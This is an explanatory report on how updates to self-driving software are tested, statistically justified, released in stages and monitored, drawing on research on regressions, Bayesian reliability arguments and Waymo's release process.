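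Too much training can have the same effect. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of reinforcement learning in simulation. With more rounds, its success rate fell from 55.09 to 45.12 per cent, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

Li and colleagues tested repeated updates on two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They trained each planner further on seven groups of recorded scenarios, one group after another. They then compared the result with the original planner in closed-loop simulation, using a score from 0 to 1 and a pass-or-fail measure. The table gives the results of their main series of updates on 56 scenarios.

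| Planner | What the further training changed | Score before | Score after | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | All weights | 0.528 | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Small added layers only | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Added layers, with replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner | All weights | 0.823 | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small added layers only | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
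| Diffusion Planner | Added layers, with replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |

Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the new training data, prevented nearly all of the damage to Diffusion Planner with 512 examples per group. Most of that damage came from the last group, labelled "stationary". When the researchers moved this group earlier in the order, the next round of training largely undid the harm. The order of the updates therefore partly determined whether the final planner was usable.

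None of the 24 series of updates in the main experiment measurably improved on the original planner. Across the 12 that used PlanTF, the updated planners failed 146 times in scenarios that the original had passed and passed 56 times in scenarios that the original had failed. Tests on recorded drives would have missed much of this. Six of the 12 final PlanTF models looked better than the original in those tests, but all 12 drove worse in closed loop.

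Forgetting can't explain the whole result, because training on all seven groups together avoided much of the loss but still didn't beat the original planners. With only 56 scenarios, the tests could miss modest gains, although on a larger set of 630, every final planner the researchers tested scored below the original. These are small research planners trained with simple methods, and a company with fleet data and years of experience would probably do better. The further training in *RoG-DAgger* did raise SimLingo's success rate on both familiar and new routes, but those averages don't show how many routes SimLingo newly failed.

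*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the original model's weights unchanged and training small add-ons on the hard cases. The car uses the original model when the add-ons are uncertain. This preserves what the model already does well, provided the system correctly identifies when to use an add-on. If it misclassifies a wet road as a flood, it may use the wrong add-on.

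### People who know the old faults

A driver who supervises the same car every day learns where it makes mistakes. They may watch closely at a junction where it tends to brake late, and relax a little on a road where it has never gone wrong. An update can suddenly change where the car makes mistakes, so that what the driver has learned is no longer correct.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect with a simple online game. Paid players had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could also decline the advice and have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Someone who always accepted would break even:

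0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0

To make money, players had to learn when the system was wrong, for example whenever the object was a blue square. A player who knew this could reject the bad advice and earn 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers updated the system so that it was right 85 per cent of the time. For some players, the update added no new kinds of mistake, and they did better than they would have without it. For others, the system began to make mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. Those players did worse than they would have with the less accurate old system, because they had to learn the system's faults again.

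A worst case shows how large the loss can be. Suppose all of the updated system's mistakes are on objects that a player has learned to trust it with. If the player carries on as before, they accept its advice in 80 per cent of rounds, and it is right in 65 per cent and wrong in 15:

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2

Their earnings fall from 3.2 cents a round to 0.2, although the system has become more accurate.

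Bansal and colleagues mention updates to Tesla's Autopilot as a similar problem, but they did not study drivers. Few studies have followed the same drivers before and after a real driver-assistance update, which would test the effect directly. The effect could be worse in a car, where a driver might go months without seeing a new fault. Players in the study found out after every round whether the advice had been right, and met a mistake about once in five rounds. But a driver who supervised constantly, as the rules for driver assistance require, would depend less on knowing where the faults were.

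Driverless cars have no driver to adapt to them, but other people still do. Remote agents get used to the questions that cars running a particular release tend to send, and Atlanta's schools told bus drivers to take extra care near Waymo cars. An update can make these habits outdated too.

### Keeping the old release

Updating as rarely as possible also carries risks. A company that rejected the new model in the opening example would keep using one that makes 500 mistakes instead of 400, and it would already know about some of those mistakes. Waymo could hardly have let its cars keep passing school buses until it found a repair with no possible side effects. An unchanged release can also become less suitable as roads and traffic change, which Sculley and colleagues list as a drawback of freezing a version.

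The total number of mistakes doesn't settle the matter, because some do more harm than others. Suppose each of the 200 new mistakes does k times as much harm, on average, as each of the 300 that the update corrects. The update then reduces total harm only if

200k < 300, or k < 1.5

If the old model sometimes failed to stop for pedestrians and the new one sometimes brakes without need, k is well below 1 and the update is clearly worthwhile. But k may exceed 1 even when the mistakes look equally serious, because people have often taken precautions against the old mistakes and have not yet done so against the new ones. For example, a company may already keep its cars away from roads that flood, and drivers may already watch for late braking at a certain junction.

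The company can also use precautions to avoid rushing out a repair. It can keep the old release and restrict where the cars drive, as Waymo did on freeways, while its engineers check the new release for regressions.

Engineers can also train the new model to make fewer mistakes on cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues tried this with models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. When they retrained one of the hospital models on more data in the ordinary way, its overall performance improved, but it got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old model had got right. Adding a penalty for these new mistakes prevented some of them with little loss of overall performance, but preventing most of them reduced performance more.

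## How much driving shows that a system is safe, and does the evidence survive an update?

A company choosing between its current release and a new one wants to know which is less likely to kill someone. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Deaths are so rare that a fleet could drive for months without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### Three divided by the miles

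Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n miles would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Statisticians express this by saying that n miles without a failure support, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate no higher than about

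3 / n

To support a rate no higher than that of human drivers, n must be about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, published this figure in 2016. Strigini (2021) notes that 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent better than human drivers takes far more, about 5 billion miles according to the RAND figure quoted in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 43. Chance alone can change such counts by 6 or 7, so a shorter distance would not show the difference clearly.

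The probability that the car is safe depends partly on how many designs were safe to begin with, so it is not the same as the 95 per cent, though the two are easily confused. Imagine 100 different designs, of which 10 are far safer than human drivers and 90 are exactly as dangerous. Each drives 275 million miles. Nearly all of the 10 safe designs finish without a death, but so do 5 per cent of the others, which is four or five designs. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore no safer than a human driver.

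It also assumes that the miles are independent, which is false when, for example, seven cars enter the same roadworks on one day. Software can run for a long time without failing because it has not met the conditions that make it fail repeatedly. Using a nuclear example, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same researchers, considers self-driving cars. It shows that if engineers start with too little confidence in a system, more driving without failures can eventually lower their confidence further, because a very long run without failures could also mean that the conditions were easy throughout.

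### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Waymo says its cars crash less often than human drivers do, and by 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That is still less than the 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about an 11 per cent chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. Useful comparisons therefore rely on more common outcomes, such as crashes that cause a serious injury, any injury or an airbag deployment.

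In an invented example, human drivers on similar roads have one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles, so they would have 40 in 200 million miles. If the fleet has 8 over the same distance, its rate is 80 per cent lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average is about 3.4 to 15.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 61 and 91 per cent. That would be strong evidence that the fleet has fewer such crashes, but the result depends as much on the estimate of 40 for human drivers as on the fleet's count of 8.

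The figure of 40 is hard to estimate. Koopman and Widen object to "safer than a human driver" as a standard partly because a like-for-like human baseline is hard to find. A national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads that a robotaxi never uses. Drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, while American rules require robotaxi companies to report theirs, so directly comparing minor crashes can make robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing serious crashes avoids most of this problem but leaves fewer events to count.

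Koopman and Widen also warn that a fleet can reduce total risk while shifting some of it to other people. Suppose human drivers would have killed seven vehicle occupants and three pedestrians over a given distance, and a fleet kills two occupants and five pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 30 per cent, but pedestrian deaths rise by two thirds. An average can also hide a particular dangerous behaviour. The 12 school bus citations that Waymo linked to its August 2025 release came over some 14 million miles. None involved an injury, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

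### The latest ten million miles

A comparison over 200 million miles combines many releases, but passengers ride in only the latest one. In the invented example, suppose the current release drove the last 10 million miles and is five times as dangerous as earlier releases, which makes it as dangerous as a human driver. On average, the earlier releases would have had 7.6 serious-injury crashes and the current one 2. The total of 9.6 is still 76 per cent below the human figure, compared with 80 per cent if the current release were as safe as the earlier ones.

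The current release's record alone doesn't help much. The release had about a 14 per cent chance of having no serious-injury crash in its 10 million miles, and a release as good as the earlier ones would have about a 6 per cent chance of having two or more over the same distance. The company would need more miles or a more common type of event to tell the two apart reliably.

The combined figure is some evidence about the company's releases in general. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe a statistical model that treats each new system as another product of the same development process. If the last 30 releases were all good, the 31st probably is too. They point out that such a model needs detailed assumptions about how the systems relate to one another, and that engineers often struggle to show that two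 software systems are similar enough. A company that has just replaced its prediction model has little basis for claiming that the new release is like the previous 30.

### Six weeks per release

Suppose a company has 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, for a daily total of 600,000 miles. They would take 458 days to cover 275 million miles. If the company puts out a new release every six weeks, the cars drive about 25 million miles on each release before the next one replaces it.

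Under the zero-failure rule, 25 million miles without a death put the upper limit on the death rate at about 12 per 100 million miles, or 11 times the human rate. A release exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 76 per cent chance of getting through its six weeks without a death, and one five times as deadly would have about a 25 per cent chance. To reach 275 million miles in six weeks, the company would need nearly 44,000 cars.

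More common outcomes require fewer miles. At a rate of one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles, the rule requires 15 million miles without such a crash, which this fleet drives in 25 days.

On the strict view, developers must collect safety evidence from scratch for each release. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change* (2022) that the usual statistical methods require past and future failure rates to be the same, so any change to the system or its surroundings invalidates the old evidence. Retraining can cause regressions, which is a good reason to take this view seriously.

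But if the strict view is applied literally, a company that corrects one speed limit on its map loses the evidence from every mile its cars have driven. A company that knows of a fault can keep its evidence only by leaving the fault unrepaired. The old miles must count for something after a small repair, but it is hard to work out how much.

### Starting from a belief that someone can defend

Other industries have had to approve systems without enough operating experience to prove them safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how aviation rules amount to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which nobody can demonstrate by test flights. For design faults in software, Western aviation regulators ask for proof of good development practice instead of statistical evidence. Britain's nuclear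 regulator asks for both. Makers of learned driving systems can't rely on development practice to the same extent, because the established ways of verifying conventional software don't work for neural networks.

Bayesian inference combines such evidence with miles driven. An engineer first states how probable different failure rates are, given the design, the simulations and so on, which is called the prior. Each mile without a failure then makes low failure rates more probable and high ones less probable. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail, so the engineer has to invent some of it. When a system has hardly ever failed, the invented detail can determine the answer.

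Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, requires engineers to state only the claims they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those claims gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues work out that example. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 per cent on a car only just worse than human drivers, because a much worse car would soon reveal itself. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. A car 100 times safer than human drivers has a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and one just worse than human drivers has a 47 per cent chance. After 69 million clean miles, the odds are

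9 × (0.99 / 0.47) ≈ 19 to 1

which is 95 per cent. The prior belief has reduced the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the engineer had begun with only 10 per cent confidence, the method would have required 476 million.

Once people have died, the method requires much more driving than the RAND method. With 43 deaths on record, it takes about 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes about 5 billion by the RAND method. Each analysis is also conservative only for a particular claim. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the least favourable prior differs from claim to claim, so engineers can't calculate it once and reuse it.

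To use the 69 million figure, a company has to justify 90 per cent confidence that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of this confidence could come from a simple safety program that doesn't use machine learning and is easier to verify, such as one that stops the car. But Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate how well such a program works without considering the car it protects. They also note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, although its developers had taken great care over it. Such high confidence is hard to justify for a system that has driven into closed freeway lanes after a repair.

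### One per cent of doubt

Now the company releases an update. Its engineers are 99 per cent confident that the new release is no worse than the old one, which has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues' least favourable prior contains three possibilities. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows how the probability of each possibility changes.

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million clean miles with the old release | After 19 million more with the new release |
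|---|---|---|---|
| Both releases are 100 times safer than human drivers | 89% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Both are just worse than human drivers | 10% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| The old release is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than human drivers | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The old miles halve the probability that both releases are bad. But they don't help rule out the last possibility, because an almost perfect old release would have driven the same miles just as cleanly. Only driving with the new release can provide evidence against that possibility. In this example, the new release needs 19 million miles of its own, which would take the fleet of 4,000 cars about 32 days and just fit into a six-week cycle.

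If the engineers were certain that the update was no worse than the old release, the old miles would count in full and the new release would need none. If they were only 80 per cent confident, it would need about 170 million miles, or more than nine months of driving. The old release needed only 69 million because the engineers started with more confidence in its design, 90 per cent.

More driving with the old release can make up for only a little doubt about the update. If the engineers are 99 per cent confident in the update, about 93 million old miles would be enough to reach the 95 per cent target without any new ones, but old miles alone can never raise the result above 98.8 per cent. If the engineers are 80 per cent confident, the limit is about 77 per cent.

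Beyond the limit, more clean miles with the old release reduce confidence in the new one. By the same formula, 30 billion such miles would lower that confidence from 98.8 to about 77 per cent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain why this isn't a mathematical error. Someone may be 99 per cent sure that a new chess player is at least as good as the club's champion. If the champion turns out to be the best player in the world, that person should become less sure, because the original 99 per cent was an average over all the strengths the champion might have had.

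Engineers can avoid this effect if they can make a stronger claim, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call unconditional improvement. They have to be 99 per cent confident that the new release is no worse, however safe the old one turns out to be. In that case, clean driving with the old release never reduces confidence in the new one. After a very large number of old miles and n new ones, the confidence is at least

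0.99 × (1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.99 × (1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.01 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the very low rate that the engineers believe in, and p is the human rate. With no new miles, n is 0 and the result is exactly 0.99. However good the old release's record, it can't support more confidence than the engineers have in the update itself. To reach 99.9 per cent, the new release would have to drive about 214 million miles without a death, which would take the example fleet nearly a year.

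### Where could the 99 per cent come from?

Carrying evidence across an update therefore depends on showing that the new release is no worse, and engineers have to show this with something other than the old miles. They can do so for some changes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed, so it can't be worse. A monitor that brakes a car doesn't clearly meet this condition, because it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Withdrawing the cars from freeways comes fairly close to guaranteeing that the new release is no worse, provided the alternative routes aren't more dangerous.

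Retraining does not guarantee that the new release is at least as safe as the old one, because it can introduce regressions. Fewer mistakes in tests are evidence that the new release is better overall, but the safety claim is about serious crashes on real roads.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest looking at how often past changes that engineers had verified as improvements turned out to harm safety. Under the zero-failure rule, a company would need about 300 similar updates without a harmful one to support a rate of harmful updates no higher than 1 in 100. At one update every six weeks, that would take about 35 years. The company would also have to know whether each past update had made its cars more dangerous, and six weeks of driving usually can't show this. A claim of 99 per cent confidence in a retrained release is therefore mostly a judgement about tests and simulations.

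Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be too optimistic to skip this argument and use everything the company has learned about the old release's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if the new release is certainly no worse. An update might repair only the severe faults, which testing would have exposed quickly, and leave milder ones that are harder to detect. Clean tests of the new release are then less reassuring than the same tests would have been for the old one. In one of their examples, after 10,000 clean tests, reusing the old evidence this way gives an expected failure rate of about 83 in a million, while the least favourable result is 138 in a million.

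Their results are more encouraging about gross faults. They consider safety systems such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the worst expected failure rate consistent with these beliefs is 11 per cent, because the engineers have not ruled out a replacement that always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce the figure to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104 per cent. But further tests can never reduce it below 0.1 per cent, because the engineers claimed only that the old system's failure rate was no higher than that.

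The first miles driven with a new release can quickly show whether it fails every few thousand miles, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it kills someone every 50 million miles.

### Letting confidence grow with the fleet

If nobody can establish a car's death rate before it carries passengers, some of the evidence has to come from trips with passengers. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) contrast this with traditional safety engineering, which assumes that the first vehicle sold is safe enough and will need no further changes. They propose that a company could deploy cars whose expected safety is acceptable but considerably uncertain, as long as it can rely on feedback from the road to reduce that uncertainty aggressively.

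Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such a company could expand. They work out the probability that the fleet completes a given amount of future driving without a mishap, rather than estimating a failure rate. If engineers are 92 per cent confident that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, then after any period without one, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fleet will complete five times as much driving again without one.

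The calculation considers the most troublesome fault that might be present. A severe fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very mild one probably won't cause any in the next period either. The worst fault lies in between, with about a 69 per cent chance of having stayed hidden so far. Given the clean record, the probability that the system has this fault is

(0.08 × 0.69) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 5.7%

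If the fault is present, it has about an 84 per cent chance of causing a mishap during the next period, which is five times as long. The overall chance of a mishap is therefore 0.057 × 0.84, or just under 5 per cent.

For a fleet of constant size, two clean months support 95 per cent confidence in the next ten. A growing fleet does the same amount of driving sooner, so the confidence covers less time. If a company adds cars at a steady rate from the start, its total driving increases with the square of time. One clean year then supports confidence until total driving is six times as large, which happens √6, or 2.45, years from the start. The confidence therefore covers the next 1.45 years instead of the next five. If the company suddenly adds cars faster, the period shrinks further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a fourfold increase in production cuts it from 7.2 years to 4.5.

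A company's predictions about safety far into the future still depend mostly on its prior belief. To be 95 per cent confident that the system will be safe over 100 times as much driving as it has already done, the company must have been about 95 per cent confident before it started that the system had no fault. Without a good reason for that initial confidence, it is exposing other road users, including pedestrians who were never asked to accept the risk, to a growing fleet only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

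Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable to believe that a metro train or a heavy truck in an open mine is free of dangerous faults, but they do not expect anyone to have much confidence in this for a car in general use on public roads. For such cars, they extend the method so that engineers need only some confidence that the failure rate is very low, and they give a simpler approximation for early tests. In their example of the approximation, engineers with 80 per cent confidence in a low accident rate could be 90 per cent confident of avoiding accidents over three times the driving done so far. This holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

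An update complicates this further because the clean record belongs to the old release. Suppose the company installs a new release on 40 of its 4,000 cars. Together they drive 6,000 miles in a day, which would support confidence in another 30,000 miles, so the total can grow sixfold at each step. Five steps would bring it to more than 25 million miles, so a six-week cycle leaves time to expand gradually. But at every step, the engineers need the same 92 per cent confidence that this release has no dangerous fault. Even if nobody accepts that figure, gradual expansion is useful because it limits how many people a bad release can harm before anyone notices the problem.

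### What the log leaves out

These calculations also depend on what a company records when something goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by allowing a dangerous action. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure it was, and Salako and Muhammad examined whether engineers can still make a cautious claim from them.

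Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can make an enormous difference after even one failure. In the paper's example, engineers are 90 per cent confident in advance that the monitor meets a very strict target, and enough clean decisions raise their confidence in a less strict limit to 95 per cent. The monitor then fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the engineers will calculate that a finite number of further clean decisions can restore the 95 per cent. If it does, their confidence can drop to zero, and no amount of clean operation will restore it.

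This happens because the engineers never ruled out that a good monitor might make only one type of mistake. Suppose every monitor that meets the limit sometimes intervenes unnecessarily but never allows something dangerous. A single dangerous decision would then prove that this monitor doesn't meet the limit, but engineers couldn't see that from a log that records only "one failure". They can avoid this result if they have evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both types of mistake, but recovery may still take about a thousand times as many clean decisions as they would estimate from the less detailed log.

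When the type is missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the worst one. Recording the software version, driving conditions and other details of each decision at the time is better, because reconstructing them later can be difficult. For example, if the monitor made the car brake and nothing happened, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to know whether braking was a mistake.

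The paper uses illustrative targets and counts a monitor's decisions rather than miles or crashes, so it doesn't show how much driving any actual fleet would need. Its results also hold only between significant software updates. Once a company retrains the monitor or changes its decision threshold, engineers need a further argument to justify using the old log. If that log doesn't record software versions, they can't tell from it which failures belong to the software now in the cars.

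## How are updates tested, released in stages and withdrawn?

No developer can drive a new release far enough to measure its death rate before the next one replaces it, so companies put each release through a series of less demanding checks and install it on more cars as it passes them. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a release is ready. The company published its own criteria partly to encourage one.

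Suppose a company's cars react late when a cyclist swings out around a parked van, so engineers retrain the network that predicts where other road users will go. The cars currently run release 41, and the retrained network will go into release 42. The engineers now have to find out what else the retraining changed.

### What the change can reach

Testing an update starts with an impact analysis, which lists the parts of the system that depend on the changed part. If the update changes how the system predicts the movements of other road users, for example, the list includes the planner, which uses those predictions to choose a gap in traffic. A feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses, like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release, may use them too.

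*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for machines that act in the physical world, recommends such an analysis for every change that affects safety. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which check that what worked before still works, while a change to core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. It also advises against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score has improved.

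Release 42 probably needs the fuller evaluation, even though the engineers only wanted to change how the car responds to cyclists. They can trace which programs receive the predictions, but they can't tell which predictions the new weights will change, so the safest course is the slow one of rerunning every test.

### Running fewer tests

Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tried to shorten this step with a method called CRISP. They simulated two driver-assistance functions, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. They built 224 tests from seven vehicles and 22 road scenarios, and the tests took 59 hours to run. All of them passed. The researchers then applied five updates, one at a time.

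CRISP first runs the tests that passed by the smallest margins before the update. In a test that requires a minimum gap of 20 metres, for example, the margin is how far beyond 20 metres the car stayed. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, CRISP can skip six of them and test only the vehicle with the smallest margin, on the assumption that the others would give the same result. Engineers choose how similar the margins must be. The table shows the results at the setting that skipped the most tests.

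| Update | Tests that failed after it | Failures found | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: only a tenth of the braking force | 46 of 133 | 85% | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Cruise control: shorter gap, weaker maximum braking | 23 of 133 | 96% | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Lane keeping: only a tenth of the steering | 33 of 91 | 82% | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping: plans fewer steps ahead | 25 of 91 | 32% | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
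| Lane keeping: weaker response to bends ahead | 7 of 91 | 100% | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |

On average, CRISP saved 3.3 hours and found 79 per cent of the failures. With a more cautious setting, it saved time on both cruise-control updates and missed no failures. In the fourth update, it missed 17 of 25 failures because vehicles that had behaved alike before the update no longer did. The other eight would still have been enough to stop the release, but an update that failed only in tests CRISP skipped could get through.

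The running times in the table add up to about 24 hours for the full set, not 59, and Bombarda and colleagues don't explain the difference.

CRISP was tested on conventional controllers, not trained networks, so the results may not carry over to release 42. It assumes that a test passed by a wide margin before an update will probably still pass afterwards. That assumption was already weak for the shorter-gap update, where CRISP took nine tests to reach the first failure and random order took about three. Retraining could weaken it further, since two networks with the same score can fail on different inputs. The five updates were also crude, making between 8 and 36 per cent of the relevant tests fail, whereas a regression in a real release might appear in one test in 10,000.

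### Old drives and silent passengers

Engineers can next test the new release on drives that the fleet has already recorded. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), an early account of the company's methods, describes two ways to do this. In one, a simulator replaces the software that drove at the time with the new release. Developers can run these simulations themselves and cover far more miles than real cars could. But a recorded cyclist can't respond to how the new release drives, so the simulator needs a model of human reactions. Waymo acknowledged that such models are uncertain.

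In the other, the candidate drives a real car on public roads with a trained operator at the wheel. When the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo considers this method highly credible because the candidate controls a real car nearly all the time, but the result still depends on simulating the few seconds that matter most.

A new release can also run in the background in cars that the current release is driving, which is often called shadow mode. Release 42 receives the same sensor data as release 41 and computes what it would do, but the car logs its commands without carrying them out. This works well for testing predictions. If release 42 forecasts that a cyclist will swing out within two seconds, engineers can check where the cyclist was two seconds later.

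Running release 42 in the background while release 41 drives works less well for testing driving decisions. Release 42's choices never change what happens next, so the test can't show how its mistakes might compound. Reviewing the log is also a lot of work. If the two releases disagree once per 100 miles, a fleet that drives 600,000 miles a day produces 6,000 disagreements a day, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

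### Who approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, software limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and how much harm would follow |
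| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieval |
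| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each known bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether engineers resolve them on time |
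| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and readiness to suspend them |

The owner of each method reports on the release. A committee of senior managers uses these reports to make a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the decision. The reviewers use judgement to weigh the criteria together, without a formula or a fixed order of priority, though single events have blocked releases. Waymo's guidelines don't include the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell what result would make a release fail.

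The Board can also approve a release with conditions. For example, it can exclude driving in dense fog or cap the fleet's total miles, and it can allow fewer of those miles in a city where heavy rain is common. It also sets how quickly the release spreads through the fleet. A cap on miles limits the harm from a mistaken approval, because the expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven.

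### Reopening the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for end-to-end systems. Developers break a broad claim, such as "the car is safe around cyclists", into narrower ones until they can attach evidence to each. They must also look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

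Part of this argument needs checking again for release 42. The claim that the car leaves cyclists enough room may rest on simulations and on distances measured in service, and both come from release 41. The evidence that the brakes work is unaffected.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that engineers mark in advance the claims whose evidence is provisional or needs monitoring, and check those first after an update. Software can then repeat the checks that need few resources, while people review the highest-stakes claims. Engineers can find which claims a change affects by following recorded links between parts of the system and parts of the argument. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one such method relies on people to remove false positives. For a retrained network, missed effects are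 a bigger worry than false positives, because no recorded link connects a changed weight to how the system handles a school bus, for example.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around the safety case and deals with this worry partly through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. For instance, the claim about cyclists might require that cars come within a metre of a cyclist in no more than one of every 10,000 passes. If cars running release 42 do so in one of every 5,000, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to correct the software or rethink the argument.

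*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says the safety argument should never be invalid while cars are in service. Engineers would therefore have to set some thresholds low enough to give a warning before the risk becomes unreasonable.

According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's safety case mainly argues that the company's release process reliably produces safe releases. The team that develops the safety case is independent of the people who run the tests. Waymo doesn't need a new argument for every release, but a harmful release that passes the process, such as the August 2025 release, is evidence against the process itself and therefore against later releases.

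### What forty cars can reveal

After approval, the company installs release 42 on a small first group of cars. In the earlier example of a 4,000-car fleet, a group of 40 would drive 6,000 miles a day.

Now suppose that release 42 doubles the rate of some dangerous event from one per million miles to two. The company will raise an alarm if the count is so high that an unchanged rate would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time. After one million miles, an unchanged rate gives one event on average. The chance of three or more is 8 per cent, which is too high, and the chance of four or more is 1.9 per cent, so the alarm needs four events. With the doubled rate, the average is two, and the chance of four or more is

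1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 14%

The company will probably miss the change. Ten million miles of driving would usually reveal it, but the first group can't drive that far soon enough for the result to be useful.

| Miles with the new release | Average events, old rate | Average events, doubled rate | Events needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the change | Time for 40 cars | Time for all 4,000 |
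|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% | 167 days | 2 days |
| 10 million | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% | 4.6 years | 17 days |

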